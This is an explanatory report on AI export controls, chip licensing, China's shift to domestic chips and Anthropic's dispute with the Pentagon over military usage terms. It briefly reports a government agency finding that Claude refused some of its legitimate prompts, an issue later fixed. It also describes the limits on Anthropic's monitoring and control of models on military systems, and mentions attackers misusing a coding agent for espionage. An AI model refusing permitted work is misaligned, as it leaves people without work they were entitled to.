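# Frontier AI developers between rival security blocs: export controls, government pressure and decoupling

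## What AI developers depend on and which governments can cut it off

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Nearly all are American, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or Chinese, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The industry developed through exchange between the two countries. Chinese laboratories trained models on American chips, American laboratories hired Chinese researchers, and American venture funds invested in Chinese start-ups. Since 2022, and much faster in 2026, both governments have come to treat this exchange as a danger. Each is now at the centre of a bloc, a group of states that regard technology held by the other group as a security risk.

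Alignment pressure here means a government pressing a company to side with that government's bloc when choosing customers, suppliers, staff or permitted uses. The term is unrelated to "AI alignment" in the technical sense, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If the pressure goes far enough, it results in decoupling, where two technology industries no longer rely on each other's chips, models, capital or people.

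A developer needs five things that a government can withhold: chips, computing power rented from cloud companies, the freedom to sell its models (or to use someone else's), capital, and people. For most of these, only the American and Chinese governments matter much. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) put the two countries' combined share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about ninety per cent.

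### The American export control system

Most American restrictions rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act, codified in the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology. An "export" means sending an item out of the country in any manner, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. The Act also gives the government power over reexports (from one foreign country to another) and changes of user within a foreign country, so American jurisdiction can still apply to a chip long after it has left the United States. None of these definitions includes services, though the Act does cover a short list of activities by Americans, such as helping with missiles or chemical weapons.

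The President exercises these powers mainly through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and keeps a list of controlled items. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS can review applications case by case, or start from a presumption of approval or of denial, and a presumption of denial is close to a ban.

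BIS has two further instruments for targeting particular companies. The first, the Entity List, names foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy; suppliers need a licence to send them controlled items. The list's weakness is that it covers little beyond the organisations it names. In November 2020 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS never listed Honor, and Honor resumed dealing with American suppliers. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this kind of gap with a rule that extended the restrictions to any company owned 50 per cent or more by listed ones, which Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) calls a departure from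 long-standing policy. Within weeks BIS suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless the suspension is extended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

The other instrument is the is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain items, customers or activities. The Act expressly allows BIS to inform a person "individually by specific notice". Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) explains that a letter can cover items that no published rule controlled when it was sent, and that BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, shortly before it issued general rules. The lawyer in that report complained that companies could not find the restrictions on any control list and that they were treated unequally. Such letters may also escape the Congressional Review Act's requirement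 that agencies submit new rules to Congress. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, notes an exception for rules addressed to an identified entity, and a letter to one company appears to fit it.

### Chips

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. On 7 October 2022 BIS imposed controls on advanced computing chips and on the computers that contain them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts. A year later it tightened the technical limits and changed whom the rule covers. Since November 2023 the licence requirement has followed a company's headquarters, so that the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.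 Some exporters came to doubt whether this still held, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed it in May 2026. ("D:5" is the group of countries under an American arms embargo, China among them.)

Washington can also restrict chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad falls under the EAR if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS applied this rule to Huawei's suppliers in 2020 and has widened it since. Almost all advanced chip factories depend on American tools, so the rule reaches most of the world's production. The United States negotiated matching controls with Japan and the Netherlands for the chipmaking machines made there.

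China does not make the best chips, but it can withhold materials and shut foreign sellers out of its market. It has put export controls on gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets. According to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about one Nvidia chip in 2025, after Washington had approved its sale, and effectively blacklisted another. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust review, which included a requirement to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

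### Rented computing power

Few developers own all the data centres they use. Anthropic, for instance, rents from Amazon and Google. Because of a four-page letter, American export law barely restricted such rentals for most of the period since 2009.

In October 2008 a company asked the US Bureau of Industry and Security how the Export Administration Regulations applied to cloud computing, then a new business. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that providing computational capacity is a service outside the regulations, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider is therefore not the exporter of the results its customer takes away, and it has no duty to ask for the customer's nationality. Sending the customer controlled software or manuals is still an export, however. An American provider also needs a licence if it knows, or is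 aware of a high probability, that its service will directly assist work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons.

BIS wrote this when renting a computer mattered much less than owning one. A Chinese company could not lawfully buy an advanced Nvidia chip, but the general understanding at the time was that it could rent time on the same chip in Malaysia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS supported a bill to give it explicit power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but BIS went ahead with a rule on rented computing anyway in November 2026.

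### Models: weights, hosted access and open weights

Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model weights. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture (the description of how the numbers combine) and enough hardware can run the model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary hard drive.

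A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, or it can publish the weights. If it sells hosted access, it can cut off any customer it can identify, and a government with authority over it can order it to do so. Once it has published the weights and other people have copied them, neither the developer nor any government can recall them. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) reports that most top American models are available only as hosted services, which has earned their developers far more direct revenue, while many Chinese companies publish weights and have won users around the world by doing so. An American developer can therefore lose its foreign customers overnight, while a Chinese developer with an open-weight model cannot lose the users who already have it, though it earns little from them.

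These differences make it hard to apply export law to models. Sending weights abroad resembles exporting technology, while hosted access looks more like a service under the reasoning of the 2009 letter. Published material is mostly outside the EAR, and Congress wrote in the 2018 Act that unilateral controls are generally less effective for items widely available from foreign sources.

The first American attempt at a general control on weights was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. In ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim, then of the research organisation RAND, said that the rule covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (FLOP) and exempted weights that their developer had published. He said that no publicly available model had crossed that threshold at the time. A cluster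 of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, would reach it in 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months.

The rule also sorted the world into three tiers for chips and weights:

- The United States and 18 close partners were largely exempt from licensing.
- Most other countries could import chips under conditions, chiefly through data centres that BIS had approved in advance, with caps on total computing power.
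- China, Russia, North Korea and others under arms embargo faced a presumption of denial.

A developer can calculate before training starts whether a model will exceed a threshold set in operations, but the number of operations is a poor measure of capability. Chan describes Chinese laboratories that work hard to get more out of each operation because they are short of chips. A model built that way could match a controlled one while staying under the threshold. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports other objections from industry. A trade group warned of fragmented supply chains, and an Nvidia vice president said the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security".

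On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, but the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the original rule in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the repeal removed the control-list entry for model weights.

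There is no longer a published threshold above which a model needs a licence. BIS can still act by individual notice, which is arguably harder for a developer to plan around than the threshold was. The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline went to a single company, when the government was enforcing no general rule on model weights.

China's main instrument for technology is an older one, a catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted, maintained by the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology. To export a restricted technology, the Chinese party needs official consent before it begins substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer, and then a licence for the signed contract. "Export" covers any transfer from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or technical cooperation, including patent licences and technical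 services. In August 2020 the ministries added personalised recommendation technology and certain AI interfaces to the restricted part. Washington was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok, and the new entries meant that a sale that included the app's recommendation algorithm would need Beijing's approval too. The catalogue was not written with the weights of general-purpose models in mind, but a Chinese draft of October 2026 addresses them directly.

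### Capital and ownership

Frontier AI is so expensive that the investors available to a developer can determine whether it keeps up. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to spend over $53 billion on AI over three years, while the four largest American data-centre operators planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese start-ups have far less money than Alibaba, and foreign investment would help them.

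The United States restricts both incoming and outgoing investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and the President can block them. In 2023, President Biden signed an order restricting American investment in advanced chips and certain kinds of AI in China, and the Treasury issued the detailed rule in 2024.

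China's counterpart is its security review of foreign investment, in its present form since January 2021. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, leads it together with MOFCOM. Foreign investors must notify the authorities before taking control of a Chinese business in fields that include important information technology and other key technologies. The process consists of a preliminary check of 15 working days, a general review of 30 and, for deals that raise concern, a special review of 60 that can be extended. The authorities can forbid an investment or attach conditions to it. If the investment is already complete, they can order the investor to sell and restore the earlier state of affairs. The decision is final under Chinese law, so the parties cannot appeal to a court.

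### People

A developer can also violate export law without sending anything abroad. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) determines that country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in China who has since become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance for staff at an American national laboratory, gives letting someone read a specification, discussing it aloud and providing hands-on training as examples of a release.

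The deemed export rule does not cover American citizens, permanent residents, certain protected people such as refugees, or fundamental research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* explains. The rule is a small nuisance for a laboratory that publishes its work, but if a laboratory keeps its methods secret and employs many researchers on work visas, a new control on what those researchers handle every day could stop them from doing their jobs.

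China can control people's movement more directly. Its exit and entry law lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving the country if they judge that the departure may endanger national security or interests.

### Weaponised interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offered a general explanation of why these few points of control give two governments so much power over companies elsewhere. They argue that global networks tend to grow lopsided. Newcomers connect to the node that already has the most connections, because that is where the customers and the savings are, and after some decades most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state that has legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can turn the hub against others in two ways.

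A state can watch what flows through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and it can cut an adversary off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

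Hosted AI models fit the theory closely because a provider can refuse service and see much of what its customers do. Anthropic detected a cyber-espionage campaign in September 2025 because the attackers were running it through Anthropic's own coding agent. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. When someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware, the developer can neither cut off access nor monitor use. Chips are a strong chokepoint but allow little surveillance, since processors do not send Nvidia data on what they are computing, and BIS has had to rely on exporters' paperwork and on inspections.

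The United States and China each control hubs that the other depends on, which limits how freely either can use them. In 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell in China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. Farrell and Newman also expected the targets of such pressure to look for ways around the hub. This matches Chan's account of China since 2022, in which the controls have slowed the country's AI laboratories in the near term but have also pushed its government into a campaign to make nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home.

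## Chinese developers and the American chips they train on

Chinese developers still train most of their leading models on Nvidia hardware, four years after Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. The most important developers here are Alibaba, which runs its own cloud business, and the start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Their main options for computing power are to use chips they already own, buy the weaker ones that Washington licenses for sale to China, rent time on better ones in other countries, or switch to Chinese processors, above all Huawei's.

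The mix of chips varies by developer. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than the others on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors.

### The H20 and the H200

When BIS set its first limits in October 2022, chip designers made products that fell just below them. BIS tightened the limits a year later, partly to stop this, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Nvidia then sold China the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with the rules. Chinese customers bought hundreds of thousands of H20s, which brought Nvidia $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). DeepSeek became famous in January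 2025 for models it had optimised for the H20. Chinese developers can still draw on this older stock of chips.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted the H20 as well, with no grace period for stock on hand or pending orders. No other customer wanted the chip, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025), though Brookings gives $5.5 billion. The department reversed the decision in July. According to Sims, in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest product, and officials hoped that sales would keep China reliant on American chips. But by then the Chinese authorities were telling AI companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making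 it.

President Trump made a larger offer in December 2025, saying China could have the H200. This chip has the same processor as the H100, the standard training chip of 2023, but more and faster memory. BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, compared with about 2,400 for the H20.

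The terms are in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau, on these conditions:

- The chip rates below 21,000 TPP and moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from its memory.
- The seller ships no more than half as many units to China and Macau as it ships of the same product to customers in the United States.
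- Chinese sales neither delay American orders nor take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample of every batch in the United States before export.
- The buyer screens whoever uses the chips remotely, and the exporter gives BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in third countries, so an H200 could go to Alibaba in Hangzhou more easily than to an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China, and that Washington collects a 25 per cent tariff when they enter. Washington cleared ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Licensing data that a House committee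 released in November 2026 show approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026.

Beijing let in few H200 chips. Chinese companies had bought none by mid-May. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, under import licences that the Chinese authorities granted case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's US allowance was thought to be 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had already cleared US export controls.

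Brookings offers several explanations for Beijing's refusal. China wants its own chip industry and will accept weaker models for some years to get one. It also saw Washington permit, ban and again permit the H20 within a few months, and Washington could likewise ban the H200 after Chinese laboratories had learned to build good models on it. Brookings adds that Beijing cares less about having the best model than about getting adequate ones into factories and offices quickly, and that Chinese developers are learning to make do with domestic chips.

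On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter just ended. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The American government had not publicly asked Nvidia to stop. World Journal's *貝森特：Nvidia晶片Ｈ200賣中國的政策不變* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said H200 sales could continue and that he expected no change of policy.

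Kress was interim chief executive because Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and the loudest advocate of selling to China, had resigned on 12 November. The press had reported on his private life, including a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence; Beijing has denied trying to spy on Huang. BIS put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist later in November, though Nvidia says it had cut the company off in June 2025. The board reinstated Huang within two weeks. ITPro's *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as CEO* quotes the board as saying it had first heard from "senior levels of the United States government". Trump was instrumental in Huang's return, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better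 CEO'* (2026), while members of Congress from both parties objected. Nvidia now has a board committee for national security and export controls, and in early December Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips abroad.

### Renting abroad

The most advanced chips, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, were never offered to China, but Chinese developers could rent them. The 2023 headquarters test did not apply to a Malaysian data-centre company, which could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence and give a customer in Shenzhen remote access. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for such purchases. Reuters attributes the growth of this rental business in places such as Singapore to the eighteen months between the announcement that the rule would not be enforced and its replacement.

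Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The institute expected smuggling to supply another 7 per cent by the end of 2027. Brookings, by contrast, thought in June that the reported rentals looked marginal. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that summer that Moonshot had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, and Moonshot's reaction to the new rule, described below, does not suggest that remote access is marginal.

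BIS was still hesitant in the spring. In its 31 May guidance confirming the headquarters test, BIS (2026) told genuine data-centre operators that they need not stop using their existing chips "until further notice".

### The rule of November 2026

The notice came less than six months later. BIS (2026) released an interim final rule on 15 November, shortly after the Republicans lost the midterm elections and in the middle of the Huang affair. The rule took effect on 19 November. In its press release, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually disclaim authorship of their own regulations, and WilmerHale reads the phrase as a sign that the government was split on whether to issue the rule.

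The core of the rule is a control on data centres. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the ratings of all the chips involved. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, another country under an American arms embargo, or Macau. The control applies wherever the data centre is and whatever its owner's nationality, so an American cloud company's site in Malaysia is not exempt.

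BIS tried to anticipate the obvious ways around the limit. It adds "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's capacity between two buildings and running them as one. According to Holland & Knight, the control also applies when a customer from another country trains models for a Chinese company or supplies it with models. If the operator of a foreign data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Chips already abroad can fall under the control later if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit.

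The one notable exception is for "commercial recommender systems", software that only ranks or suggests products and content. For these, the exporter only has to report the arrangement. ByteDance could in principle keep renting foreign chips to recommend TikTok videos, but it could not exceed the limit to train a chatbot.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of their intended use. BIS considers these countries likely transit points for diverted chips. About 40 countries were already under such a requirement, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The rule also sets special terms for the United Arab Emirates. The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing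 partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. In guidance of 1 December, BIS gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and said it would review requests case by case. The severity of the rule depends on how many licences BIS grants, which is not yet known.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. It makes a large exception to the 2009 letter on cloud services, although the statute has not changed. Anyone challenging the rule has an obvious argument, because BIS supported the remote-access bill, which Congress has not passed, and so seems to have thought it needed new powers.

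BIS responds by regulating what happens to the chip. If the owner of a server in Malaysia begins renting it to Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" of the server, which the Act covers. This reasoning is harder to apply to an operator that had Chinese customers before 19 November and has changed nothing since. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition such an operator would be breaking. BIS warns in the rule only that operators without a licence may "face future export restrictions", though that may be enough to deter a business that needs new chips every year or two.

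BIS also now maintains that the 2023 control always covered chips exported on a Chinese company's behalf, including cases where that company remotely used more than half of a data centre's capacity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions "significant but contestable". BIS advises companies in violation to report themselves, so an operator that rented most of its machines to a Chinese laboratory in 2025, in the common belief that this was legal, must now decide whether to do so.

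China's Commerce Ministry said that the rule violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened unspecified countermeasures, but it has so far held back. On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, days before it was due to expire, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Letting the suspension lapse would have been an easy way to retaliate. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that Beijing still had many options and was being patient while Washington made up its mind.

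### What 12 million TPP buys

An H100 has the same rating as an H200, about 15,800 TPP, so the limit comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Reuters rounds this to 750. The limit allows about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200, a Blackwell chip that rates about 36,000. The abandoned Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence, under its allowance for low-volume orders.

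Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s manage about 3×10^17 operations a second. Suppose that a developer wants to do a training run of 2×10^25 operations, the size that outside estimates commonly give for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It would take

2×10^25 ÷ (3×10^17) ≈ 6.7×10^7 seconds,

or a little over two years. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold for model weights in the Diffusion Rule, would take more than ten. Chips of this kind work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that can train in 8 bits might halve these times. It would still finish a GPT-4-sized model a year after starting, and nobody at the frontier can wait that long.

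The limit also appears to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. Ten customers with 100 H100s each would exceed it.

A developer that stays below the limit can still answer users' queries, run experiments or fine-tune a finished model. A few hundred good chips are enough for these tasks, and a company could rent that many at each of several unconnected sites. It could not pretrain a model this way, because pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, requires thousands of chips to exchange results continuously. BIS would count sites that exchange results like this as linked.

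The limit on renting looks odd given the H200 licences. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the 10,000 H200s that several internet companies have received could complete the 2×10^25-operation run in about two months and the 10^26 run in about ten. Washington was willing to let such companies own up to ten times that many. The November rule therefore restricts companies that rent, such as Moonshot, more than large ones that have both an American licence and Beijing's permission to use it.

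### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new rule could delay this to the first quarter of 2027 or later (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times its size.

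Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. One of Reuters' sources said the company expects the interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, in which case Kimi K4 might not appear until around mid-2027. The source said the capacity available in China could not replace it.

Moonshot has scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, The Information reported. It is now looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it can train on their processors. Moving to Europe may not help much, because although European countries are not among the five that now need a licence for every shipment, the control on data centres applies there too. A European provider could rent Moonshot several hundred chips without BIS's approval,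 but would need it for several thousand.

These reports are weak evidence of what the rule has done so far, because they rest on anonymous sources and most of the delay they describe is a forecast. GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in a written response that obstacles to distillation hurt in the short term, because they affect the later training that improves an existing model, while limits on rented computing power hurt the big pretraining runs behind new flagship models. If he is right, the rule's main effect will show in the models due in 2027.

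### Huawei as the alternative

Running a finished model on Huawei's chips is easier than training one on them. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend processors. Training requires thousands of processors to work in sync for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the rest. Most large Chinese companies would also have to rework and retest their training code for Ascend, because they wrote it for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

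DeepSeek has gone furthest towards training on Chinese chips. It plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Nikkei Asia. The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that in September Huawei brought its next AI chip forward by nine months, to early 2027. Huawei is also working on a design called LogicFolding, which stacks chips to let Chinese factories get more performance without the Dutch machines they are not allowed to buy. Huawei says the design will match TSMC's 1.4-nanometre technology by 2031.

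Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have a commercial reason to avoid depending on Huawei for processors, because Huawei competes with them in cloud computing, AI models and consumer services. Some are developing their own chips.

### Do the controls slow China down or speed up its substitutes?

Critics of the controls concede that the restrictions hurt Chinese developers in the short run. Brookings, which considers the policy a failure, wrote in June 2026 that Chinese models were several months behind the best American ones on industry benchmarks, and it blamed the shortage of computing power. Bessent thinks that China may be many years behind in chips. Chinese laboratories have kept the gap in models much smaller, partly through efficient design, partly through distillation and partly by obtaining Nvidia chips despite the controls.

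Chinese developers choose American chips when they can, which supports the view that the export controls constrain them. They bought the H20 in huge numbers, rented Blackwell chips across South-east Asia, and took the H200s that Beijing let through. Triolo, who doubts that China is still critically dependent on American chips, told VOA that Chinese industry still struggles to supply enough training capacity. Moonshot would have little reason to fear losing half a year if domestic chips were already good enough.

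The opposing case concerns the longer run and relies mainly on Huawei. The United States cut the company off from American technology starting in 2019, and in September 2023 Huawei announced a phone with an advanced processor made in China. Huang argued in May 2025 that controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 per cent without stopping China from developing competing technology (Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*, 2025), though he was speaking for the company that had lost the sales. A year later Brookings put the American share of China's AI chip market at zero. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales the following autumn showed that this was premature, but the estimate may be about right again now that the shipments have stopped. On this view, each new restriction guarantees Huawei customers, who provide the money and practical experience it needs to catch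 up.

Beijing would probably have wanted a Chinese Nvidia under any export policy. Brookings gives an example that weakens its own side of the argument. In the early 2000s, without any American embargo to prompt it, China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments until its own network, UnionPay, was strong enough to compete. Beijing also blocked the H200 when Washington was eager to sell it. The controls seem to have mattered more for Chinese companies, which liked Nvidia's products and did not want to switch. After the H20 affair, they could no longer tell their government that the American supplier was reliable. More licences for older chips are therefore unlikely to restore the dependence that American officials hoped for.

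Both sides also cite the quality of Chinese models, which is weaker evidence than it looks. DeepSeek's models of January 2025 nearly matched the American frontier, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close enough in July 2026 to start a debate in Washington about restricting Chinese models. Critics take this as proof that the controls do not work. But DeepSeek had optimised its models for a chip that Nvidia was still allowed to sell, and Moonshot, if Kratsios is right, had access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Their success therefore shows that the controls had many gaps, but it is little evidence of what a Chinese laboratory could do without Nvidia.

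Chan proposes using the performance of Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips as the yardstick. He expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term, and the switch to Chinese chips to make China's industry harder to pressure later. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year", in which Huawei will have to prove that its systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. DeepSeek's V5 is likely to be the first prominent attempt.

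## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets the terms of military use

Chip controls put outside pressure on Chinese developers, but American developers can also come under pressure from their own government. The clearest case is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label it had normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on the label.

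### The contract and the two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two lawsuits, set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

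The two exclusions existed only in the contract. Once Claude Gov is running on a military system, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic does not receive the scores, so Anthropic might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the policy.

Anthropic also uses training to limit what its models will do, and those limits stay in the model wherever it runs. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but the government later cited the episode in court.

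In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, until early March.

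### The argument over "all lawful purposes"

The government's case begins with accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not a software supplier. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On this view, the Pentagon objected to needing a company's permission.

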